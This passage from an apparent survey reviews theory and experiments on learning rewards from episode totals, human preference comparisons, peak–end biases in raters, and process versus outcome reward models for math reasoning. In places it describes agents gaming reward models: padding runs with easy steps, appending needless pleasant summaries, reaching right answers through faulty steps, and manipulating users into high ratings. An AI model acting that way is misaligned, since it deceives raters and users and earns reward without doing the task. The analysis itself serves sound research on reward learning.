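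Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm look at each finished run and decide where to cut it before asking for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each segment. It could, for instance, cut on either side of a ticket purchase. Under the usual method of analysis, this freedom doesn't improve the bound, which is lowest when the segments are equal. Each segment's contribution grows exponentially with its length, so one long segment raises the bound more than several short ones lower it. With rewards of up to 0.1 per step, cutting 100 steps into segments of 70, 10, 10 and 10 makes the exponential part of the bound about four times as large as cutting them into four segments of 25.

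This is limited evidence against choosing cuts to suit each run. The guarantee allows for the largest possible reward at every step, so it is no tighter for a run in which two or three steps decide the outcome. Equal segments did best in the experiments, but Liu and colleagues tested unequal segments only with the same cuts in every episode. They leave open whether a better algorithm could gain from segments chosen for each run.

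### Learning from recorded runs

So far the learner has chosen its own runs. In *offline* learning it has only a fixed set of recorded runs, such as last year's bookings, and must find a good policy without trying anything new. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue that in this setting, data with only a total for each run are no harder to learn from than data with a reward for each step, "up to polynomial factors in horizon".

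The result depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the recorded runs represent what a new policy would do. There are two ways to measure it:

- *Step coverage* compares how often the new policy and the recorded policy take each step, and uses the largest ratio.
- *Trajectory coverage* does the same for complete runs.

Suppose the recorded agent chose at random between two options at each of six steps, and the new policy always picks the first option. The new policy takes each of its steps twice as often as the recorded agent did, but it produces its full sequence of steps 64 times as often. With 100 steps, the step ratio is still 2, but the trajectory ratio is about 10³⁰. If learning from totals required trajectory coverage, long tasks would need an infeasible amount of data.

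Jia and colleagues proved that step coverage is enough. Their method finds the step rewards that best fit the recorded totals, then hands them to an ordinary offline learning algorithm. With high probability, the fitted rewards misjudge a new policy's average return by no more than about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

In this bound, n is the number of recorded runs, C is the step-coverage ratio, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The true reward must be among the candidates, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

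It is surprising that this works, because errors at different steps can cancel, as they did for the ticket and the message. The proof rests on what Jia and colleagues call the change of trajectory measure lemma. It says that if errors in the totals are small on the recorded runs, they stay small under the new policy, with the average squared error growing by at most a factor of about H³C. In outline, the argument has four steps:

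1. Take a situation that many recorded runs pass through. Once the situation is known, what happened before it gives no further information about what happens after it.
2. Suppose the reward error accumulated before that situation varied a lot from run to run. The later steps couldn't reliably cancel it, since they don't depend on how the run got there. Some totals would then be badly wrong, and the data rule that out. So the accumulated error must be nearly the same in every run that reaches the situation.
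3. Situations where this fails are rare in the recorded runs. Step coverage makes them at most C times as common under the new policy.
4. The new policy therefore almost always moves between situations where the accumulated error is pinned down, and its total error stays small.

The remaining errors are much like the potential-based shaping described earlier, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The ticket-and-message confusion is consistent with the lemma because step coverage fails in that example. If the agent sends a message after every refundable ticket and never otherwise, its situation must include which ticket it bought. The recorded runs then never show the agent skipping the message after a refundable ticket, so the ratio C is infinite.

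"Up to polynomial factors" also allows a large practical difference. For a fixed error, the bound on the number of runs grows as H³, so going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies it by 1,000. Jia and colleagues don't know whether those factors are necessary.

For language models, step coverage has no advantage over trajectory coverage, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. A model's situation at each word is everything written so far, so the last situation contains the whole trajectory, and the two kinds of coverage become the same. The same should apply to an agent that keeps the full log of its run in view. The theorem is more useful for robots and other systems in which many different histories lead to the same situation.

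### Learning from totals while acting

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), by the same three researchers and Fan Chen, studies online learning. An online learner has no recorded runs, so the paper uses *coverability*, which measures how well the best possible data set could cover every policy under consideration. When coverability is good, the paper's algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy from totals alone. Its guarantee is within about a factor of H of a comparable guarantee for step rewards.

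To work out which steps matter, the algorithm follows its new policy for the first h steps and then switches to a fixed reference policy, repeating this for every h from 1 to H. Runs that switch after step 3 and after step 4 use the same policy at every step except step 4, so comparing their totals helps show what that step was worth.

Jia and colleagues could fit the rewards first and then look for a policy, because they assumed the offline data had good coverage. An online learner that fits the rewards first can get stuck, because a wrong reward model can lead it to choose runs that never expose the mistake. Chen and colleagues show that in the worst case it never recovers, however many episodes it has. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the rewards and the estimates of future return together, preferring optimistic ones that still fit the data.

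Coverability can't be dropped either. Chen and colleagues constructed two-step problems, described by d features, that a learner can solve in about d²/ε² episodes if it sees the reward for each step, but that require a number of episodes exponential in d if it sees only the total. Doubling d multiplies the first number by about four and squares the second. Learning from totals is as hard here as a known search problem in which nearly every choice earns the same reward, so the learner gets no hint of where to look until it is almost there. These problems must have very poor coverability, because otherwise the algorithm above would solve them quickly.

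The results fit together once the conditions are side by side:

| Result | Learner sees | Source of runs | Cost of coarse feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | Total of each run | Online | Polynomial |
| Du and colleagues, scores | Total of each segment | Online | Almost none from longer segments |
| Du and colleagues, thumbs | One thumb per segment | Online | Exponential in the largest segment total |
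| Jia and colleagues | Total of each run | Offline, good step coverage | Polynomial |
| Chen and colleagues | Total of each run | Online, good coverability | About a factor of H |
| Chen and colleagues, hard case | Total of each run | Online, poor coverability | Exponential in the number of features |

The data a learner needs can grow exponentially for two separate reasons. One is reducing a large total to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the other is searching a space of policies in which one run reveals little about the next. Numerical totals avoid the first problem but not the second, and they help only a learner that has a record of the steps it took. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Zhuo and colleagues that without this record, exponential growth in H is unavoidable in the worst case.

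### What carries over to comparisons

People who train AI systems compare two runs more often than they score one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring one run depends on the difference between the two returns, through the same logistic curve used for thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The finding that segment length hardly matters for numerical scores therefore doesn't carry over to comparisons. The coverage results do carry over, and Jia and colleagues again need only step coverage, but their error bound gains a factor of V·exp(2V), where V is the largest possible return. For a V of 10, the exponential alone is about 485 million. They regard exponential dependence on V as inherent in the Bradley–Terry model.

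Chen and colleagues report that learning from comparisons between trajectories is as efficient as learning from their total returns. But they scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and leave out a constant that depends on how sharply the judge's choices respond to a difference in return. That constant can be enormous if the judge almost never picks the worse of two very different trajectories.

These are worst cases, and comparing runs can avoid them in a way that rating single runs can't. In the earlier example, runs with totals of 10 and 9 both got a thumbs-up almost every time. A person comparing the two would pick the better one 73 percent of the time, which a learner can detect within a few dozen comparisons. Comparing each of them with a run that totals 0 would be no more informative than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. So with comparisons, the data needed grows exponentially mainly when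 the two runs are far apart and the learner already knows which is better. Shorter segments should help here too, since they limit how far apart two totals can be, although Du and colleagues did not analyse comparisons.

All of these results assume that the judge's errors are random noise, with no bias. Even work on poor raters makes a version of this assumption. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater's competence by two numbers, one for how consistently the rater chooses and one for how closely the rater's idea of the reward matches the true one. An incompetent rater can be far off, but the errors have no preferred direction, so they cancel out across many raters.

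A bias that most raters share does not cancel out. If people regularly prefer run C to run A, a learner choosing between policies that produce these runs will settle on C, whose return is 5 lower. Its regret then grows by 5 per episode instead of in proportion to √K.

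## Do people judge an episode by adding up its steps?

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people add up the rewards of all the steps before choosing between two runs. People might instead add up something other than rewards, such as how far each action fell short of the best one available. Or they might judge by a few memorable moments without adding anything up. That would be a more serious problem, because a reward model that sums over steps could not reproduce their judgments, whatever number it gave each step.

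### Rewards or missed opportunities

A person might compare two short videos of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash swerves and escapes with a scrape. The first video has the higher *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within a segment, because nothing bad happens on screen. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suspect that most people would prefer the second.

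They propose that people compare segments by *regret*. In the previous section, regret was the return a learner gives up over many episodes. Here it is what one segment loses compared with the best possible behaviour. If every action has a certain result, the regret of a segment σ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^{*}(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[\,r_1 + \dots + r_n + V^{*}(s_{\text{end}})\,\big]$$

where V*(s) is the return that the best policy would collect from situation s onwards, and r₁ to rₙ are the rewards in the segment. The formula takes what the agent could have achieved at the start, then subtracts what it collected and what it can still achieve.

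In an invented example, the first car starts in safety, with a value of 0. It collects no reward or penalty during the clip and ends with a certain crash ahead, worth −10, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 10) = 10. The second car starts where the best possible result is a scrape, worth −1. It is scraped during the clip and ends in safety, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. Under the usual logistic curve, the partial returns of 0 and −1 predict that 73 percent of people will choose the car about to crash, while the regrets predict that almost nobody will.

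When results are uncertain, the general version of regret scores each action by its average consequences. Skipping the visa check would count as a mistake even when the traveller gets through, and so would buying a lottery ticket that wins. Partial return counts only what happened. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, depending on their training and on how the question is presented in the interface, though knowing the outcome can also affect how they see the decision.

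### How well each model predicted people's choices

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and taught them a delivery game in which a van moves one cell at a time across a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars and hitting a sheep loses 50. Each move costs 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface, a coin adds 1 dollar, and a roadblock subtracts 1. Participants learned these rules by driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

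Because the true rewards were known, each model could assign a probability to every choice. The first column of numbers below is the average penalty on choices held back from fitting, calculated with the negative logarithm used to train reward models. The second column converts that penalty into a probability. A model that gave every observed choice this probability would get the same penalty.

| Model | Average penalty | Equivalent probability |
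|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicted people's answers better, but neither model predicted them well. Part of the shortfall was unavoidable because participants could answer "same", and any model's loss on that answer is at least 0.69.

A second analysis held the difference in partial return fixed, at either −1 or −2, to test whether anything else affected the choice. People tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's situation more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This makes sense if they see a segment as part of a longer journey. Three moves towards the destination have the same partial return as three moves away from it, but they leave the van with less far to go.

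Knox and colleagues then fitted reward functions to the human preferences under each model and computed the best policy for each. With only about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced a nearly optimal policy more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did, although the regret model's policy nearly always earned more reward. The researchers had collected a second batch of preferences solely to help the partial return model, which produced policies worse than moving at random without it. So in a small grid, more and better-chosen data can largely make up for a wrong assumption about what people add up.

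Some errors would remain no matter how much data was collected. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal and the task ends. Adding 2 to every step's reward changes it to +1, so the best policy is now to never reach the goal. Yet comparing equally long segments by partial return can't reveal a constant added to every step. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons by regret always identify a reward function with the right set of best policies, but this is useful only to the extent that people compare by regret.

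The choice between the two models matters much less for complete runs. If two runs start in the same situation, finish the task and involve no chance, they differ in regret by the same amount as they differ in partial return. For the three booking runs, where a perfect run has no penalties, regret is the total penalty. The start and end states matter when a rater sees only a segment or compares runs that began in different situations.

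### Raters who don't know the best policy

A person can judge regret only by recognising the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues designed the delivery game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best move was usually hard to work out, and the regret model still predicted choices better. It is less clear that this would hold in a task where raters can't even spot the bad moves.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that a rater who doesn't know the best policy has no meaningful way to estimate regret. They assume instead that the rater adds the rewards in a segment to a rough guess about how the agent will carry on. Leaving out the discount factor, a segment of n steps then scores

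$$r_1 + \dots + r_{n-1} + \hat{Q}(s_n, a_n)$$

The last term is an estimate, with some error, of the return from the final step onwards if the agent keeps behaving as it has so far. The rater only needs to extrapolate to make this estimate. This rater would prefer a robot approaching a goal to one retreating from it, even if both were at the same average distance from the goal.

Unlike regret, this score doesn't adjust for a bad start. Suppose refundable tickets and nearby hotels had sold out before one booking agent began, and it got the best return still possible, −4. A second agent had every option open and carelessly got −2 when it could have got 0. The first agent did better by regret, which is 0 for the first and 2 for the second, but the second did better by the score of Assmus and colleagues or by a plain sum. A rater might well favor the first agent when asked which worked better,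 and the second when asked which trip they would rather take.

The experiments in *SP3O* involved no people. In the robot tasks, the researchers generated preferences from a known reward, using the actual remainder of each run in place of a person's guess at it. In the text task, a toxicity classifier supplied the preferences. The experiments therefore show that an algorithm can learn from such preferences, but they did not test whether people have them.

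Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, note that people often think about what might have happened, so a rater may react to an outcome the agent nearly reached or to what it seems about to do. Neither is in the record of steps that a reward model learns from.

### A few remembered moments

Partial return is a sum of rewards, and regret is a sum of shortfalls. Psychologists who study how people look back on an experience have questioned whether people judge it by adding up its parts.

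*Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) contrasts two ways of judging a whole experience. One is to add up how it felt at every moment, so an extra unpleasant minute always makes the total worse. The other is to take a weighted average of a few "snapshots", so an extra minute that is only mildly unpleasant can make the whole episode seem better.

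In their first experiment, 32 students watched short, plotless films. Some were pleasant, such as one of penguins diving off a glacier, and others were unpleasant, such as a medical film of an amputation. Each film had a short version and one about three times as long. While watching, the students moved a slider to show how they felt, and after each film they marked their overall pleasure or displeasure on a 100-millimetre line.

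Length made little difference to how people rated the films. The unpleasant films averaged 29 seconds in the short version and 84 in the long one, but average displeasure rose only from 55 to 65. Displeasure couldn't triple on a scale that stops at 100, so this alone doesn't rule out adding. The pleasant films are harder to reconcile with adding. Extending a film of waves on a beach from 29 to 100 seconds lowered its rating from 51 to 45, although viewers' average slider rating stayed positive throughout. Only 16 people saw each version, so the drop for any one film may be chance, but across all six pleasant films the extra length did not reliably raise ratings.

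The most extreme slider rating and the rating over the last ten seconds predicted the overall verdict much better. The sum of these two ratings correlated with the verdict at 0.78 on average for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. When Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for the two ratings, the correlation between length and verdict fell to 0.06 and −0.02, respectively. They call this weak link between length and verdict *duration neglect*. The *peak–end rule* is the tendency to judge an episode by its most intense moment and its final one.

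The films are stronger evidence for duration neglect than for the peak–end rule. Fredrickson and Kahneman had chosen films that changed little from beginning to end, so the peak, end and average ratings were much alike. For the unpleasant films, the peak and end ratings correlated at 0.91, and the end added almost nothing beyond the peak. They report that the average slider rating offered no new information.

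*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes a better-known experiment, also from 1993, in which participants held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful, but less so. When the researchers asked which trial they would rather repeat, most chose the longer one. Anyone adding up the pain would have chosen the shorter trial, because the longer one contained all the same pain plus more.

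*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) provides the largest body of evidence, a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes. The peak and end correlated with the overall verdict at 0.58 (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), which accounts for about a third of the variation in verdicts. Duration had essentially no effect.

People can give extra weight to the beginning of a sequence (*primacy*) or to the end (*recency*). In the meta-analysis, the peak and end together predicted verdicts better than the beginning did, so there is little sign that first impressions dominate. Fresher memory may not fully explain the weight of the ending. In an earlier study by Fredrickson, which Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, new acquaintances talked for three half-hour sessions. Their feelings during the last session closely matched their view of the whole relationship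 if they thought their contact was ending, but the match disappeared if they expected to continue another day. A rater may therefore give extra weight to the last step of a finished trajectory, but not to the last frame of a clip cut from the middle of one.

### When the average predicts better

The peak–end rule has a serious rival in the plain average. Alaybek and colleagues found that the average of all moments predicted overall verdicts about as well as the peak and end did. In longer and more varied episodes, it may predict them better. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, review several such results:

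- In three national samples, people reconstructed a day episode by episode and then judged it as a whole. An average weighted by how long each episode lasted predicted the judgement best. People largely ignored how the day ended, and peaks mattered mainly when they made comparative judgements.
- For holidays of 2 to 16 days, an average over 24-hour periods best predicted how happy people remembered being.
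- For meals, people neglected duration, but the peak and the end had little effect either.
- For complex, varied experiences, the subject of *From Experience to Memory*, the average again did better than the peak or the end.

Li and colleagues conclude that the peak–end rule predicts people's judgments best for intense episodes that divide clearly into parts. They also report that it predicts less well as time passes. Between three and seven weeks after an event, people begin to rely less on remembered moments and more on general knowledge of what such events are like. Someone who rates an agent's run right after watching it is well within the period when peaks and endings count most.

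*Mental effort and discomfort* reports that after a mentally demanding task, the average, the peak and the end each helped predict how much effort and discomfort people remembered, but the total did not.

The difference between averaging and the peak–end rule matters for a reward model. If two segments have the same number of steps, the one with the higher average also has the higher sum, so raters who average will rank them correctly. This is a good reason to compare segments of equal length. Complete trajectories often differ in length, and averaging can then rank them incorrectly. A run of 6 steps with two errors averages 0.33 errors per step, while a run of 12 steps with three equally bad errors averages 0.25. Raters who average will prefer the run with more errors, and an agent could improve its ratings by padding its runs with easy steps.

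### The booking runs judged by their worst and last steps

The peak–end rule would distort judgments even if all runs had the same length. For example, a judge might score each booking run by averaging the penalties for its worst and last steps.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each step | 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| Total cost | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Worst step | 3 | 2 | 2 |
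| Last step | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of worst and last | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

Adding up the steps ranks the runs B, A, C from best to worst. The judge ranks them in the reverse order, C, A, B. Run C ranks first because its four errors count as one and its last two steps were fine. Run B ranks last because its only error is both its worst step and its last, so that error counts twice.

Suppose that a reward model learns from many such verdicts, including comparisons with a flawless run, which fix the zero point. The judge compares runs by their peak–end scores, with random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model is built to treat each score as a sum, so training fits step rewards that add up to −1.5 for run A, −2 for run B and −1 for run C. The comparisons don't determine how to divide the −1 among run C's four errors, so the table below divides it equally.

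| Error | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable ticket (A) | −3 | −1.5 |
| Wrong terminal in the itinerary (B) | −2 | −2 |
| Each of the four errors in run C | −2 | −0.25 |

The learned reward now penalizes a hotel an hour from the meeting an eighth as much as a wrong terminal, though the two are equally harmful. An agent that had to choose between the ticket mistake and all four of run C's errors would make the four errors, gaining 0.5 in learned reward but leaving the traveller worse off by 5.

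More varied runs would reveal part of the problem but not solve it. A run with only one of run C's errors, somewhere in the middle, also scores (2 + 0) / 2 = 1. No single penalty per error can total 1 for both one error and four. If the data compare each kind of run with a flawless one equally often, the best-fitting penalty is about 0.3 per error. That is too low for the run with one error, slightly too high for the run with four, and far below the true penalty of 2.

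The same judge would also reward a pleasant ending. If the agent in run B followed its faulty itinerary with a correct and friendly summary of the hotel details, the last step would have a penalty of 0 and the run's score would improve from 2 to 1. A reward model trained on runs like this would reward the summary itself, and the agent would learn to add one whether or not anyone needed it.

### From people's own feelings to an agent's work

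All of this depends on whether the psychology applies to people rating an agent's work. Most of the evidence concerns people's own pain, pleasure or effort. A rater is unlikely to suffer when an agent books a distant hotel, and can often reread the log.

Fredrickson and Kahneman describe a 1992 study by Varey and Kahneman in which people judged someone else's unpleasant experience from a list of discomfort ratings, one for every five minutes, on a scale from 0 to 10. Although these judges had no pain of their own to remember, the peak and end still explained 94 percent of the variation in their judgments, and duration only another 3 percent. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, even though the extra five minutes of discomfort raise the total from 15 to 19.

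This is quite like reading a log with a penalty beside every step, and it suggests that people can fail to add up the numbers even when they have them. It doesn't show that they used only the peak and the end, because the longer series also has a lower average (4.75 compared with 5). They also weren't judging whether anyone had done a good job.

Li and colleagues asked people about someone else's work, surveying 324 outpatients about their doctors at a hospital in Xinjiang, China, typically about four minutes after the consultation. Patients' trust in the doctor correlated at 0.86 with their rating of the end of the visit, 0.84 with their rating of the process and 0.83 with their rating of the high points. These figures are too close to show that the ending mattered most. The patients also gave all the ratings in one survey, so a good general impression could have raised every answer.

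Asking raters to score a run as they watch may not make their final verdict more accurate. In *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, Isik and Vessel (2019) showed 30-second films of landscapes and dance to 50 people. Half used a dial to report their enjoyment throughout the first viewing, while the other half just watched. The two groups' overall ratings did not differ significantly, though with 25 people in each group the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also measured enjoyment, and participants were told to ignore matters such as video quality. Scores given along the way are still useful because a computer can add them up, so the trainer no longer needs the person's overall verdict.

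Advance notice may help more. In a second experiment, Fredrickson and Kahneman had 96 students rank the films after seeing them all. Some knew before watching that they would have to choose films for a videotape for other people, and the rest found out afterwards. For the unpleasant films, the correlation between length and ranking was 0.24 with notice and 0.12 without. People who know what they will have to judge seem to give somewhat more weight to an episode's length, though still not much.

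The wording of the question also matters. In a study of well-being, Back (2025) found that peak and end effects depended on whether people were asked for a global judgement or something more specific. According to Li and colleagues, duration regains some weight when researchers draw attention to it. An interface for rating an agent's run could draw attention to the number of steps, or the number of errors found so far, by showing it next to the box for the overall rating.

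Bewley and Lecue designed their interface with the peak–end rule in mind. They showed raters two short videos side by side, looped endlessly with no time limit, so that people could review every part many times. They hoped this would partly reduce the effect, but didn't measure whether it did.

No experiment appears to have tested directly whether people follow the peak–end rule when they judge an AI agent's trajectory. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) draws on the rule to hypothesize that a person supervising a robot sees its behaviour steadily improve up to some peak, then steadily worsen until the person steps in. The method estimates where the peak was and uses the decline to generate training comparisons. The paper does not test whether people's overall verdicts depend on peaks and endings.

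A rating is probably least likely to reflect the sum of an episode's steps when someone reads a long log once and then rates the whole thing. The sum is a safer assumption when people compare short clips of equal length that they can replay, because they rely less on memory and averaging ranks the clips in the same order as adding. But this is an inference from studies of films, cold water and hospital visits.

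Researchers could test this directly by showing raters the same four independent booking errors at the start of one run and at the end of another. A person who adds or averages would rate the runs equally, while the peak–end rule would give them scores of 1 and 2. Researchers could then show one error to some raters and four to others, keeping the worst and last steps the same, to see whether the number of errors affects ratings at all.

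## Do step labels train better models than outcome labels?

If people can't reliably combine the steps of a long run into one judgment, one remedy is to ask them about each step separately. This takes far more work than checking the final result, so researchers have tested whether it trains better models. Most of the experiments use mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and a person can check every line. In these experiments, step labels produce a modest and variable gain in correct answers, and a larger gain in avoiding or spotting faulty reasoning.

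### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model in two ways on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In the outcome version, the model wrote many solutions to each problem and then trained on those that reached the right answer. In the process version, it learned to imitate solutions written by people, which showed every step.

The trained model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and the researchers selected one either by majority vote on the final answer or by using a reward model. An *outcome reward model* learns from solutions labelled only by whether the final answer is right. A *process reward model* learns from labels on the steps, in this case 9,856 human labels on 1,560 solutions.

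The researchers then measured two kinds of error: wrong final answers, and solutions with a right final answer but at least one faulty step. To find the second kind, people read 200 solutions with right final answers from each model.

| How the model trained | What chose the solution | Wrong answer | Faulty step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
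| On human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| On human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| On human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The outcome-trained and process-trained models have almost the same final-answer accuracy. With majority voting, the outcome-trained model gets 765 of every 1,000 problems right, and the process-trained model gets 777. But about 151 of the 765 correct answers come from solutions with a faulty step, compared with about 89 of the 777. Counting only correct answers with no faulty steps, the totals are about 614 and 688, a gap about six times as large as the gap in final answers.

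An outcome label can't show this gap because a sound solution and a lucky one get the same label. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the right answer, 12. Training on right answers therefore reinforces the false statement along with the correct arithmetic. An automatic check can easily filter out wrong answers, but it doesn't protect a student who reads this explanation.

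The figures for faulty steps are noisy. The rate for the model in the first row is 7.9 percent if both raters must agree on an error and 31.7 percent if one is enough. The large differences also come mainly from imitating human solutions rather than from step labels. The last two rows isolate the effect of the labels better because only the reward model changes. In that comparison, step labels lowered both error rates by less than one percentage point.

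One reason is that the outcome reward model had partly learned to judge steps without any step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77 percent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than checking the final answer by working it out internally. When they trained the outcome version against this reward model's scores instead of the answer check alone, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other settings a bad step can help the outcome, as when an agent manipulates its user into giving a high rating.

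### 800,000 labels on harder problems

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024), by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, used many more labels and harder competition problems, from the MATH dataset. Its own dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. They knew the correct final answer but didn't see a reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one method.

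At first, labellers judged several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all were bad. Many of the resulting solutions contained reasonable remarks that made little progress. For the remaining 95 percent of the data, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first bad step. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current process reward model. There were ten rounds of labelling, and the researchers retrained the model between rounds. The model must be wrong about at least one step in such a solution, so the label is sure to correct an error.

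Lightman and colleagues had a fixed model based on GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Each reward model picked the solution it scored highest, and a computer checked the answer. The process reward model picked a right answer for 78.2 percent of problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4 percent, and a majority vote for 69.6 percent. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions. On recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions per problem, the process reward model scored 72.9 percent, the outcome reward model 63.8 percent, and the majority vote 61.3 percent.

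The process reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, but if one drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of step scores, the same form as a return.

These results don't isolate the value of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome reward model trained on about ten times as many, sampled at random, while the process reward model trained on a selection of hard cases. Training both on the same human-labelled solutions would have removed this difference but hurt the outcome reward model, since only 14 percent of those solutions had right answers.

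### The same solutions with different labels

Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. Paying people to label everything again would have cost too much, so the large process reward model stood in for them. It labelled solutions for much smaller reward models, which had used about 200 times less computing power in their initial training. Each small reward model learned from the same solutions with one of three kinds of label:

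- the position of the first wrong step, according to the large reward model;
- a single verdict on whether the whole solution was sound, also from the large reward model;
- an automatic check of the final answer.

Models trained on first-error labels made the best choices among 500 solutions at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Those trained on the single verdict came second, and those trained on the answer check came last. This comparison separates two advantages of step labels. Replacing the answer check with the single verdict removes solutions that reach the right answer by luck from the positive examples. Replacing the single verdict with the first-error label adds only the location of the mistake, since both labels mean that every step is correct when a solution is sound. So knowing where flawed solutions went wrong helped, as the credit assignment problem would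 predict. Jia and colleagues' proof that totals can suffice with good coverage doesn't rule out a large difference at the dataset sizes people can afford.

The researchers used the same setup to measure how much it helps to choose which solutions to label. A small reward model first scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions they selected, 80 percent were the wrong-answer solutions the model rated most convincing, and the rest were the most convincing of those left over. Lightman and colleagues estimate that each label on a solution selected this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. They also tried retraining the small model during the process, as in the main data collection, but this was unstable and didn't improve the results further.

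Lightman and colleagues also offer an explanation for the small differences Uesato and colleagues found. A few step labels perform about as well as many outcome labels, and the advantage of step labels appears when there are many of both. This is plausible, since PRM800K has about 80 times as many labels as the earlier study. But the stand-in labeller was more consistent than human labellers, whose judgments vary from day to day and from person to person. Lightman and colleagues also showed only that step labels produce a reward model that is better at selecting solutions. They did not use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, which is a more demanding use.

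### Step labels without people

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for a way to make them automatically. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, judged a step by what could follow it. A second language model, the *completer*, starts from the solution up to step t and finishes it K times. The label is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer:

$$\hat{c}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_k = a^{*}]$$

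Here a_k is the answer of the k-th continuation, a* is the right answer, and the term in the sum is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The *soft label* is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The *hard label* is 1 if at least one continuation does and 0 if none does. If six of eight continuations are right, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1.

Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained a reward model on them. For each MATH problem, they used it to select one of 256 solutions generated by a 67-billion-parameter model. The selected solution was correct 47.0 percent of the time, compared with 45.3 percent for an outcome reward model. They also used their reward model to train Mistral-7B, a smaller model, by reinforcement learning with a reward after every step. Accuracy rose from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on MATH and from 77.9 to 84.1 percent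 on GSM8K. With an outcome reward model, it rose to 31.3 and 81.8 percent.

These gains are real, but the labels contain no new human judgement. They come entirely from applying the final-answer check to many continuations instead of one solution. The method helps with credit assignment, much as RUDDER did by tracking changes in the predicted return, but its labels can't reflect anything the final check doesn't measure. If the check only tests whether a trip exists in the booking system, every continuation after the non-refundable ticket is bought passes, so the purchase gets a perfect label.

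### A chance of success is not a verdict on the step

Even with a good final check, the label measures how likely the *completer* is to succeed from that point, not whether the step is sound. The completer can succeed after an unsound step or fail after a sound one.

Suppose a solution to an easy problem contains the line "3 × 12 = 38", and the completer corrects the error in 30 percent of its continuations. With eight continuations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94 percent, so the line will almost certainly receive a hard label of "correct". Now suppose a solution to a hard problem opens with a valid substitution, from which the completer finds the answer only 5 percent of the time. The chance that all eight continuations fail is 0.95⁸, or 66 percent, so the substitution will probably receive a hard label of "wrong".

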